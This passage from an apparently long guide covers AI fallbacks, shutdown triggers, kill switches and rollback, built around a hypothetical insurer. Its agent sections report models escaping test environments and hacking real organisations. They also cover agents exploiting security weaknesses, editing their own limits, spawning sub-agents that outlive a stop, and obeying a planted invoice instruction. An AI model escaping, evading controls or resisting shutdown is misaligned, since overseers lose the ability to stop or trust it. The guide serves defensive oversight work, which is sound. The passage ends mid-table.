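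The study also found that even with the AI on, doctors detected adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients, a lower rate than they had earlier achieved without it, although the difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. The later patients might also have had fewer adenomas.

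*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This weakens the case for lost skill only a little, because advanced adenomas were so rare in the study that even a fall of a third could have gone unnoticed.

In a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), detection without AI held steady, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved. The study followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of such AI systems.

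Even the choice of measure is disputed. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura's data, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) used far more data, from 139 US veterans' facilities. Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points where AI became available and fell by 0.7 points elsewhere, but the effect on doctors' unaided skill remains unknown.

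Experiments outside medicine give some reason for caution. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on fraction problems, and some had AI help for the first 12. After the help ended, that group solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse without it than their assisted results had predicted. These experiments were short and did not study professionals with decades of practice, so they are weak evidence about how fast an expert's skill fades. They are better evidence that an employer cannot judge unaided skill from assisted work.

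Budzyń and colleagues later called their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems right. The evidence is strong enough to justify checking whether experts lose skill within months, but it does not establish that they do. In a published reply also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend auditing performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

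The insurer could rehearse the fallback by sending 60 of the system's 4,800 claims to assessors each day without showing them the score. This would take 12 hours of work a day, or two extra assessors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the assessors' accuracy from 95% to 90% between two periods, the insurer would need about 430 claims from each period. Collecting that many would take a little over a week per period.

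### Partial fallback in Claude Fable 5

A fallback can also take over part of a system's work while the system keeps running. Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has a fallback of this kind because Anthropic considered its abilities in areas such as hacking too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. At launch, they sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model. Users saw a notice when this happened. The fallback affected fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones.

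According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files. So if the insurer's system ran on Fable, a claim with a toxicology report attached might go to a different model from the previous claim, and the two models might score the same loss differently.

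Switching is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but companies that connect their software to the model have to set it up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, and may have no content. Unless the insurer's code checks for refusals, one could produce a blank score, which the fraud software would turn into a zero.

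According to the instructions, this fallback does not protect against an outage. Only a safety refusal triggers it, so if Fable is overloaded or its server fails, the customer gets the error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. Anthropic advises customers to make sure their usage limits on the fallback model can cover the refusals they expect.

Three days after the launch, customers needed a different kind of fallback. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, includes a log from a script that was calling Fable about once a minute. The calls began to fail at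 9:59 pm, with an error message advising callers to use Opus 4.8. Customers whose software could not make that switch had less than five hours between the order and the cut-off, on a Friday evening, to find an alternative.

In a notice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. If the insurer's system had depended on Fable and had no other model ready, 18 days at 2,000 unsettled claims a day would have left a backlog of 36,000 claims, which would have taken 90 days of overtime to clear. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so a customer who had already tested its prompts on Opus 4.8 could have switched to that model and kept operating.

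Any organisation with a partial fallback should record which model gave each answer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, before the suspension even professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable or a weaker model had responded. But Anthropic's programming interface names the model in each response, and Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, saves that name with every result. The insurer should record the model's name with every claim, because it may later have to find all the decisions that one model made.

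### Runtime assurance

Engineers who build aircraft and vehicles use a stricter design, runtime assurance, in which the fallback takes over automatically before the main system can do harm. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has four parts:

1. A capable controller does the work in normal conditions. It can be a neural network that nobody is able to prove safe.
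2. A simple controller does much less, such as braking to a halt, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly.
3. A monitor measures the vehicle's state many times a second, including its speed and its distance from obstacles.
4. A switching rule hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm.

The switch has to happen while the vehicle is still in the simple controller's recovery region, which is the set of states from which that controller can keep the vehicle safe. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400 ÷ 10). If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres, so the switch has to happen at least 50 metres from an obstacle. In the worst case, the capable controller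 accelerates during that half-second, which at 3 metres per second squared raises the distance to about 57 metres. If the rule switches at 30 metres, the simple controller can brake but can't prevent the crash.

The design is attractive because engineers do not have to prove anything about the capable controller. They have to trust only the other three parts, which are much simpler.

A fallback triggered by a monitor suits vehicles because engineers can measure speed and distance and calculate whether the vehicle can still stop. No such calculation exists for text. Whether a paragraph about drug doses is dangerous depends on who reads it and why, and a system that stops responding can also do harm, for example to someone asking about an overdose. The monitor has to interpret language, so it is usually another AI model with weaknesses of its own. There may also be no time to recover, because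 nobody can take back a message once someone has read it.

The safeguards on Fable nominally have the same four parts, with the classifiers as the monitor and Opus as the simpler controller. But Opus is a large language model, and nobody can analyse it the way an engineer analyses a braking system. The classifiers can also fail. Anthropic reported at launch that the UK AISI had made progress towards a general method of bypassing them in a brief testing period. The arrangement probably reduces harm a good deal, but it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that makes Simplex attractive.

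A text system can also leave time for recovery, as the design does. If the insurer holds each decision for four hours before sending it, about 800 decisions are waiting at any moment. When a monitor detects a sudden rise in refusals, the insurer can stop all 800 before they reach a customer. This delays every claim by four hours, which most claimants would hardly notice.

### Shared failures and overload

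A backup is of little use if it fails at the same time as the main system. This can happen when both run in the same cloud company's data centre, use the same underlying model or need the same login service. Even systems from different providers may run on computers rented from the same cloud company.

Suppose the insurer's main system and its backup are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they share, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and the backup is unavailable at least half the time it is needed.

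A model shared by a system and its fallback is harder to detect than a shared cloud, because both systems can keep running and make the same mistake. When the government suspended Fable 5, another Anthropic model was a good fallback, but it would have been useless to a federal agency after the February order to stop using all of Anthropic's technology. The right backup depends on what the organisation is guarding against, so a company that relies heavily on one provider may need two backups.

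People can also be a shared point of failure when many machines need their help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already jammed streets.

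Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes how remote workers, whom Waymo calls fleet response agents, answer queries from the cars in particular situations. That works well when cars run into trouble one at a time. In a power cut, hundreds of cars send the same query in the same hour, so staffing can't be based on an average day. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

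Stopping the cars also created hazards. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported in its account of a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. Its fallback depended partly on those crews to move disabled cars, at a time when firefighters were needed at a fire. City officials and the company agreed that they had relied on the crews too much.

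Some of the stopped cars were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is hard if the remote workers handle each car separately. The insurer could have a similar problem after a storm, when thousands of claims would arrive together. The rules would pass the unusual claims to assessors, who would be busiest on the day the system was most likely to be out.

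### Rehearsals

The easiest rehearsal to run is a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through an invented failure. One person announces that the provider has withdrawn the model at six on a Friday evening, and the others say what they would do. Although the exercise can't show whether the backup works, an hour is often enough to find that the only person with the password is on holiday, or that two managers each thought the other would call the car-hire firm.

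The insurer can test the fallback offline by running last month's claims through its rules and its backup model without acting on the results. This puts no customer at risk and checks the most important assumption in the capacity calculation, which is how many claims the rules can settle each day. If they settle 1,800 instead of 2,400, the backlog will grow by 2,600 claims a day instead of 2,000. An offline test doesn't show how well staff can work with the fallback, such as whether assessors can find the waiting claims on their screens.

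A partial live test sends some real work to the fallback. If assessors took over 5% of the system's claims for a day, they would have 240 more to decide. That would add 48 hours of work, more than an hour per assessor, so the insurer would have to pay overtime. It should run the test for a whole day, preferably a busy one.

A full switch-over is the most realistic rehearsal, but a short one can mislead. The system decides about 200 claims an hour. Forty assessors taking 12 minutes a claim can match that, but only if they set aside their ordinary work. A one-hour test would therefore look like a complete success, although the same arrangement would fail within a day. The insurer should either run the test long enough for a queue to form or count the work the assessors set aside.

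Customers may get slower or worse decisions during a live test. When the insurer switches back to the system, the system and an assessor may both process the same claim, and the insurer may pay it twice, or neither may process it. Before the test, the insurer should name someone who can end it and set the queue length at which they must do so. Afterwards, it should match every claim to exactly one decision. Where a failed test could injure someone, as with a vehicle or a hospital monitor, testing should start in a simulator or on a closed track, and a full live test may never be justified.

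How often to rehearse is a matter of judgement. The insurer could reasonably run a tabletop exercise every quarter and a live test once a year, with an extra test whenever it changes the model, the rules or the number of assessors.

### Records for the reviewer

A reviewer should start with the capacity calculation and check its inputs against real data. If the plan assumes 12 minutes per claim, the reviewer can ask how long assessors took last month. The calculation should cover a stop of several weeks as well as one of a few hours, and include the time needed to clear the backlog.

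The record of each rehearsal should give its date and duration, the share of the work the fallback handled, and the queue length at the start and end. It should also list what went wrong, who had to fix it and when they did. If nothing went wrong, the rehearsal was probably too easy. Someone should check a sample of the fallback's decisions afterwards, and the record should include the error rate they find.

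The reviewer should also ask for staff's results without the AI, reported separately from their results with it, and for a list of every supplier that the main system and the backup share. If the insurer doesn't know which cloud company its second provider uses, it should ask the provider and keep the answer on file.

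## Deciding to stop the system and stopping it

If the insurer has rehearsed a fallback, it can stop the system and send its claims there instead. It still needs a rule for when to stop, because the people who watch a fault develop are usually busy, unsure how bad it is and worried about the claims queue.

### From conditions to triggers

The five conditions NIST lists under MANAGE 2.4 are too general for a shift manager to act on, so the insurer has to define an observable event for each one.

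| Condition in the Playbook | A trigger the insurer could write |
|---|---|
| The system reaches the end of its lifetime | The provider will retire the model in 90 days, and no replacement has passed its tests |
| Risks exceed tolerance thresholds | Auditors find nine or more errors in a day's sample of 400 decisions |
| Adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity | Assessors are re-deciding the system's refusals by hand, and there are more than the 400 a day they can handle in overtime |
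| Feasible mitigation falls short of laws, norms or standards | The compliance officer has rejected every available fix in writing |
| Monitoring detects an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time | The provider warns of a security flaw, and no patch will arrive before the next day's payments go out |

The end-of-life trigger starts a planned retirement. Any of the others can stop all or part of the system the same day.

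Several of these conditions depend on whether a fix exists, which encourages delay because engineers working on a fault nearly always believe they can fix it within a day. Setting a deadline helps. If the insurer gives its team until noon tomorrow to repair a confirmed fault, the system stops at noon unless the repair has passed its tests, and no one has to argue against waiting longer.

Some events should stop a system even if they happen only once, whatever the error rate. The insurer's list of these events might include sending one claimant's medical report to another, or paying money into a stranger's bank account. A percentage threshold would miss them, since one such case among 4,800 decisions is an error rate of 0.02%.

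Outsiders may also notice a fault before the auditors do. NIST recommends collecting feedback from users and affected groups while a system is running, and that feedback should be able to trigger a stop. If ten repair shops phone on the same morning about refused windscreen claims, their calls are better evidence of a fault than most audit samples.

### Setting the alarm

Suppose auditors re-check 400 of the system's decisions each day, chosen at random, and the system normally gets 1% wrong. They will find four errors on an average day, but the number varies by chance. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding at least k errors is

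P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ C(400, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

The insurer wants to know when the error rate has risen to 3%, which would produce an average of 12 errors per sample. The table compares two possible alarms.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms when the rate is still 1% | Chance of catching a 3% rate on a given day | Chance of missing it two days running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 errors | About 2% of days, or seven a year | About 85% | About 2% |
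| 11 errors | About 0.3% of days, or one a year | About 65% | About 12% |

The alarm with the higher threshold takes about a third of a day longer, on average, to detect a real rise in the error rate. At a 3% error rate, the system makes 96 more wrong decisions a day than usual, so each delay adds about 35 wrong decisions. The lower threshold avoids this delay but adds six false alarms a year. If each false alarm led to a one-day shutdown that delayed 2,000 claims, 12,000 claims a year would be delayed unnecessarily.

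A better rule would be to set the alarm at nine errors and have it start a second check instead of a shutdown, with the auditors drawing another 400 decisions the same day. If nothing is wrong, both samples will reach nine errors only about once in six or seven years. A system with a 3% error rate makes about four extra wrong decisions an hour, so even a half-day delay adds fewer than 50. The auditors should also look at the combined total, because eight errors in the second sample would not trip the alarm but could still bring the total to 17 or more, when they would expect eight if nothing were wrong.

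An alarm based on the overall error rate often misses a fault that affects only one type of claim. Suppose windscreen claims are 5% of the system's work, or 240 a day, and the system starts getting 20% of them wrong. The overall error rate rises to just under 2%, and the nine-error alarm sounds on only about 38% of days. But a typical sample includes 20 windscreen claims, of which about four will now be wrong. A separate alarm at three errors among the 20 would catch the fault on about 79% of days and sound falsely on about 0.1%. If the insurer set up 20 such alarms, one for each type of claim, at least one would sound falsely on about 2% of days. That seems worth it, particularly as the auditors would also know which type of claim to check.

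### Whether 3% justifies a shutdown

If the insurer shuts down a system with a 3% error rate, about 21 claims wait for each extra wrong decision the shutdown prevents (2,000 ÷ 96). So a shutdown is worthwhile if a typical wrong decision does more than 21 times as much harm as a typical wait. Overpaying for a bumper by $50 doesn't do that much harm, but refusing a claim from a family whose house has flooded probably does, although the insurer could reverse the refusal if it found the mistake quickly.

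The comparison also depends on the fallback's accuracy. If the assessors who would replace the system get 5% of the same claims wrong, as in the earlier rehearsal example, a system that gets 3% wrong is still more accurate. If only the number of errors matters, the insurer should leave it running.

A simple count leaves out important things, though. The system's errors may all fall on the same people, whereas 40 assessors make different mistakes. A rise from 1% to 3% also means that something has changed, and while the cause is unknown, the rate could reach 10% by tomorrow. A reasonable policy at 3% would be to find the affected claims and stop using the system for them. The insurer would shut it down completely only if the auditors could not locate the fault within a day, or if the errors could ruin people.

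### Who may stop it

The insurer should let many people stop the system and only a few restart it, because stopping takes less knowledge. An assessor who sees five valid windscreen claims refused in a row knows enough to justify a pause. Anyone deciding to restart the system needs test results and an explanation of the cause to judge that the fault has gone.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. The system decides about ten windscreen claims an hour, so if the assessor stops it unnecessarily, about ten customers wait an hour. If a manager restarts it before it is fixed, the bad refusals resume while everybody believes the problem is over. The manager may also be under pressure to restart early, since a growing queue makes the department look bad. Someone who is not responsible for the queue should therefore have to agree to the restart.

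If many people have the authority to stop the system, some may use it too often or maliciously. The insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how much each person may stop and for how long. Any assessor or auditor might be able to pause the system's decisions on one type of claim for four hours, and a shift manager might be able to pause several types for a day. Only the head of claims or a deputy on call could stop the whole system. Because the system decides claims all night, the insurer needs a rota of people with that power.

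Wide authority to stop the system suits the insurer because a pause in claims causes no physical harm. Such authority would be dangerous for a system whose sudden halt creates a hazard, as when Waymo's stopped cars blocked emergency crews. For that kind of system, the control that staff can reach should bring it to a safe condition, such as parked at the kerb, instead of cutting the power.

Before a full shutdown, the person in charge should call whoever runs the fallback and whoever runs the fraud software, which would otherwise turn missing scores into zeros. The insurer's policy should make clear that the calls are to consult these people, not to ask their permission. If they don't answer within 15 minutes, the shutdown goes ahead.

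### The narrowest step that works

The insurer can remove the system from one function, one group of users or one context before it stops everything:

- **One function:** assessors decide windscreen claims, and the system keeps the rest.
- **One user group:** the system stops deciding claims from a broker whose forms it misreads.
- **One context:** the system stops deciding claims at night, when nobody is there to check them, or in the week after a storm.
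- **The whole system:** no claim gets a score.

Taking windscreen claims away from the system causes little disruption. The 240 claims take 48 hours of assessors' time, or 72 minutes of overtime each for 40 people. Nobody has to wait, whereas a full shutdown leaves 2,000 claims a day undecided.

However, a narrow step won't stop the harm if the insurer has misjudged the cause, so the auditors should sample the remaining claims the next day. If the error rate among them is still high, the fault affects more than windscreen claims, and the insurer should take the next step. It should skip the narrow steps if an attacker may have taken control of the system, because nobody can then tell which functions are safe.

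NIST's catalogue of security measures has a similar range of responses. The control *IR-4 Incident Handling* calls for an organisation to decide in advance which action to take for each class of incident. The options include orderly degradation, shutdown, a return to manual operation, and a switch to alternative technology. The classes include attacks and malfunctions caused by design errors, so an insurer that already follows the catalogue can add its AI triggers to its existing plan.

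### How to cut the system off

Each way of stopping a system leaves something running, so the insurer will usually need more than one.

A routing switch is a setting that determines where each claim goes. It takes effect in seconds and is easy to reverse, but it controls only the claims that pass through it. If another department's program calls the model directly, that program will keep using the model after the switch is changed.

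Blocking network access to the model cuts off such programs, including ones the insurer did not know about. They then fail however their programmers arranged, perhaps by returning a blank score. Revoking the credentials, the keys that software uses to identify itself to the provider, works wherever the software is running. But if several systems share a key, revoking it cuts off all of them. Some services also issue temporary passes that stay valid for an hour or so after the key is revoked.

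Scheduled jobs, such as a program that re-scores old claims at two in the morning, are easy to forget because they may not run until everyone has gone home. Many organisations also have supervisor software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. Unless an engineer flags a shutdown as deliberate, this software cannot distinguish it from a crash.

When the model stops, the insurer may still have hundreds of unsent decisions, as well as payments scheduled for the morning. The faulty system produced them, and they will reach customers unless someone holds them.

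For a full shutdown, the insurer could work in this order:

1. Switch the routing so that new claims go to the fallback.
2. Hold unsent decisions and unpaid payments made since the fault began.
3. Suspend scheduled jobs and automatic restarts.
4. Block access to the model and revoke its credentials.
5. Check the provider's usage records to confirm that calls have fallen to zero.

The last step matters because the insurer's screens show only the traffic it knew about. If the provider counts 30 calls in the hour after the shutdown, something is still using the model.

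### Agents in the middle of a task

An agent is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, using tools such as email or a payment service. Suppose the insurer adds one to arrange windscreen repairs. It books a garage, orders the glass, authorises the payment and writes to the customer. When the insurer stops the claims system, no more scores arrive, but stopping the agent partway through these steps can leave a customer with a booking and no glass.

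Agents can also start other work. *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* warns of secondary tasks and "spawned sub-agents", which obscure who delegated what to whom. If the repair agent has created a sub-agent to follow up on late deliveries, that sub-agent may have its own credentials and keep running after the repair agent has stopped. The repair agent may also have stored a task for later, for instance by adding a reminder to a calendar that another program reads on Friday. Stopping only the running program leaves both the sub-agent and the stored task in place.

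To stop all its agents, the insurer needs a list of them that records each agent's parent and the places where the agent can store tasks. The software that issues credentials should reject any agent not on the list, and cancelling a parent's access should also cancel its sub-agents' access. If credentials expire after a few minutes, a forgotten agent loses its access even if nobody finds it.

Good records make the rest of the job easier. Reed Smith, a law firm, describes government guidance that suggests combining the logs of individual agents into one readable log for the whole group, including which tools each agent used. With that log, the insurer can cancel actions that the agent never began and review those that it completed. Some actions will have an unknown result, such as a payment that the agent sent but the bank has not confirmed. An assessor who assumes that the payment failed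 and sends it again could pay the customer twice, so the insurer has to ask the bank first. It can also give each payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects a second attempt.

An operator can stop an agent at once or let it finish its current step. Hemingway (2026) builds examples of both in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, along with a spending ceiling and a "pattern breaker" that interrupts an agent repeating itself. These are small programming experiments on a personal blog, so they illustrate the options but don't show how well any of them works at scale. The spending ceiling is attractive for an insurer because it limits the damage even if nobody notices the fault. If the repair agent normally spends $20,000 a day, a ceiling of $30,000 stops it after $10,000 of excess orders.

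If the agent is only making mistakes, such as repeatedly ordering the wrong glass, it makes sense to let it finish its current step. If it is working around its restrictions, the insurer should cut off its access immediately and accept the half-finished bookings, because nobody should rely on such an agent to complete or undo them.

Hemingway also recommends controls that fail closed, which means that an agent stops whenever it cannot confirm that it still has permission to run. This prevents an agent from running after it loses contact with the switch. However, a fault in the switch also stops every agent at once, so the insurer needs a fallback that can take over all of their work.

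An agent with less power is easier to stop. In joint guidance on adopting agents, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency and a co-author, stresses that organisations should not give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. If the repair agent can book garages but needs an assessor to approve each payment, a sudden stop can't leave a payment in doubt.

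### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose the insurer's inspectors carry tablets that run a small model for estimating damage from photographs, so that they can work without a phone signal. A stop command reaches a tablet only when it next connects, so an inspector who spends two days in a flooded valley without a signal will keep using the faulty model throughout that time.

The insurer can give each tablet a licence that expires unless the tablet renews it every 24 hours. A withdrawn model then runs for at most one more day. But the inspector in the valley, who cannot renew the licence there, loses the tool after a day even when nothing is wrong with it. A shorter licence stops a withdrawn model sooner but causes more accidental stops, so the right length depends on whether a delayed stop or an accidental one would do more harm.

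A licence check does not work for an open model, because anyone with the published weights can remove the check from the software that runs them. A developer that wants to be able to stop a model everywhere should therefore not publish its weights.

### The joint key practices

In October 2026, US agencies published advice on handling runaway agents. The advice followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported that models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

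*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA), contains ten voluntary practices, grouped into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it particularly concerns models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards.

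The agencies add only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. In a press release, the NSA (2026) urges every organisation using AI to adopt them. That advice seems too broad for an insurer with a claims filter, but an insurer whose AI agents can spend money would do well to adopt the practices on preparation.

#### Shutdown

The agencies recommend writing a control policy in advance that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, with infrastructure to enforce the policy automatically. They also recommend building mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and running drills. Johnson reports that the advice also covers "shut down policies" that govern when a company should take a model or test offline.

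The agencies also recommend expecting agents to often find and exploit security weaknesses. If the repair agent can edit the file that sets its spending ceiling, the insurer cannot rely on that ceiling. The stop switch should therefore run on a separate machine, under credentials the agent does not have. The agencies also advise sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, which is a convenient place to cut the agent off.

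The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. It excludes actions that an attacker causes, so if a fraudster slips a line into a repair invoice telling the agent to pay double, and it does, this is not primarily a control incident. The distinction helps investigators but not the person deciding whether to stop the system, who cannot know the cause yet. The insurer should therefore use the unexplained payment itself as the trigger for stopping the agent.

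According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This is sensible for restarting, but it could delay a pause by hours unless the executives delegate that decision beforehand.

The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that in testing environments, leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. A person should be able to stop an agent even when its monitor, whether human or AI, reports nothing wrong.

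#### Evidence

The practice on collecting evidence comes just before the one on shutting down, and Hale presents them in that order. The agencies probably do not mean this as a strict sequence, because they intend organisations to use the practices continuously throughout an incident. A strict sequence would leave a harmful agent running while investigators copied its files.

The order still draws attention to the real problem that a shutdown can destroy evidence. Turning off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's plan and its latest instructions. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, in which an organisation discards machines after each task. This makes it harder for an agent to leave anything behind, but it also removes the traces that investigators need.

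One solution is to cut off the machine's network access and freeze it, which stops the harm and preserves the memory. Engineers can then copy the memory before they shut the machine down. The insurer should also write its logs continuously to storage that the agent cannot alter. For the claims system itself, the main risk is that someone fixes the prompt in a hurry and overwrites the version that caused the fault. Saving the prompt, settings and model version takes a few minutes and should come before any repair.

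### Gaps in incident management

IR 8621, NIST's report on its May workshop, has a broader scope than the key practices. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, and it records participants' views on gaps in preparation and response. The future work NIST lists includes clarifying who is responsible for what, monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and helping model developers prepare.

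*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, separates attacks on an AI system from incidents in which the system's use or failure causes harm. Existing guidance on cyber incidents, such as the guide by Nelson and colleagues, is better suited to attacks. The windscreen fault is the other kind of incident. An insurer whose security team handles all incidents may find that nobody treats a rise in wrong refusals as an incident, because no intruder has broken in and every computer is working normally.

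Raunak and Cihon propose new recommendations for misuse and malfunction that focus particularly on national security and public safety. Wrongly refused insurance claims would be a low priority under that focus, so the insurer will probably have to keep writing its own rules.

Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested plans for cyberattacks, but few have updated them for AI incidents. This is the impression of a lawyer who advises companies on such matters, and it is not backed by figures. It concerns whether plans exist, not how fast anyone could stop a system.

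### How long a stop takes

A timed drill is a more reliable measure of how quickly a system can be stopped than a manager's guess. Suppose the insurer runs one and finds that switching the system off takes two minutes, but reaching someone with the authority to order it takes 50. At 200 decisions an hour, the system makes about 167 decisions while staff try to reach that person and about seven more while an engineer switches it off. Adding another deputy to the rota might save half an hour, while a faster switch would save at most two minutes.

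In the June suspension of Claude Fable 5, about four and a half hours passed between the government's order and the first failed call in one customer's log. Some of that time was probably spent reading the order and deciding how to comply, and the technical work may have been quick. If the insurer took as long to stop its system, the system would make more than 900 decisions in that time.

Even a fast stop comes after the fault has begun to cause damage. A daily sample catches a fault only after the system has been running with it for some time, and by then a 3% error rate may have produced 96 extra wrong decisions. The insurer should measure the time from the start of the fault to the last faulty decision that reaches a customer, and find and correct the faulty decisions made in that period.

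### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

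The Act goes further than MANAGE 2.4 because it imposes legal duties and Article 14 specifies the state in which the system must stop. It is no more precise about how quickly to act, since "immediately" is open to interpretation. It also covers fewer systems. The high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so a filter for windscreen claims probably falls outside it.

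The law as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until December 2027 or later. A company with European customers should check the amended text for its type of system before relying on the original date.

### Evidence that a stop would work

The reviewer should ask for the list of triggers, the calculation behind each threshold, and the record of every alarm, including false alarms. With a threshold of nine errors and a daily sample, the insurer should expect about seven false alarms a year. The chance of a year without one is less than one in a thousand, so an empty record suggests that the auditors are not checking 400 decisions or that someone is ignoring the results.

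The reviewer can check whether staff understand their responsibilities by asking an assessor on the evening shift how to pause windscreen claims. The assessor should be able to answer in less than a minute, without having to look for the manual first.

Finally, the reviewer should ask for the log of the latest timed drill, preferably one held outside office hours. It should record when the alarm sounded, who decided to stop the system, when the last decision went out and how many calls the provider counted afterwards. If the insurer uses AI agents, the log should also list every unfinished action and what happened to it.

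## Rolling back to an earlier release

Stopping the claims system limits the harm but leaves the insurer with a growing backlog of claims. If the problem began with a recent update, the quickest fix is usually to return to the previous release, which has already decided thousands of claims at a known error rate. Rolling back works only if the insurer has kept every part of that release, and it does not correct wrong decisions already issued.

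### Why old weights may not restore old behaviour

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, because long waits made the screen appear frozen. Users preferred the better answers, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
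- On 26 March, it shipped an update that should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, to keep answers short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line came out on 20 April.

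Reloading old weights would have fixed none of these. The first two faults also overlapped. When Anthropic restored the effort setting on 7 April, the bug was still clearing the model's reasoning, so a user who tried the tool the next day could reasonably have thought that nothing had improved. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, and at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. Some customers lost patience, including one quoted in Fortune (2026) who said the company had "pretended nothing was wrong".

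Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice, describes a similar case from the year before, in which a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September. A second bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and other models from 26 August to 5 September, so for ten days anyone investigating Sonnet 4 was looking at two faults at once.

The insurer therefore needs a record of everything that made up each release.

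| Part | What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
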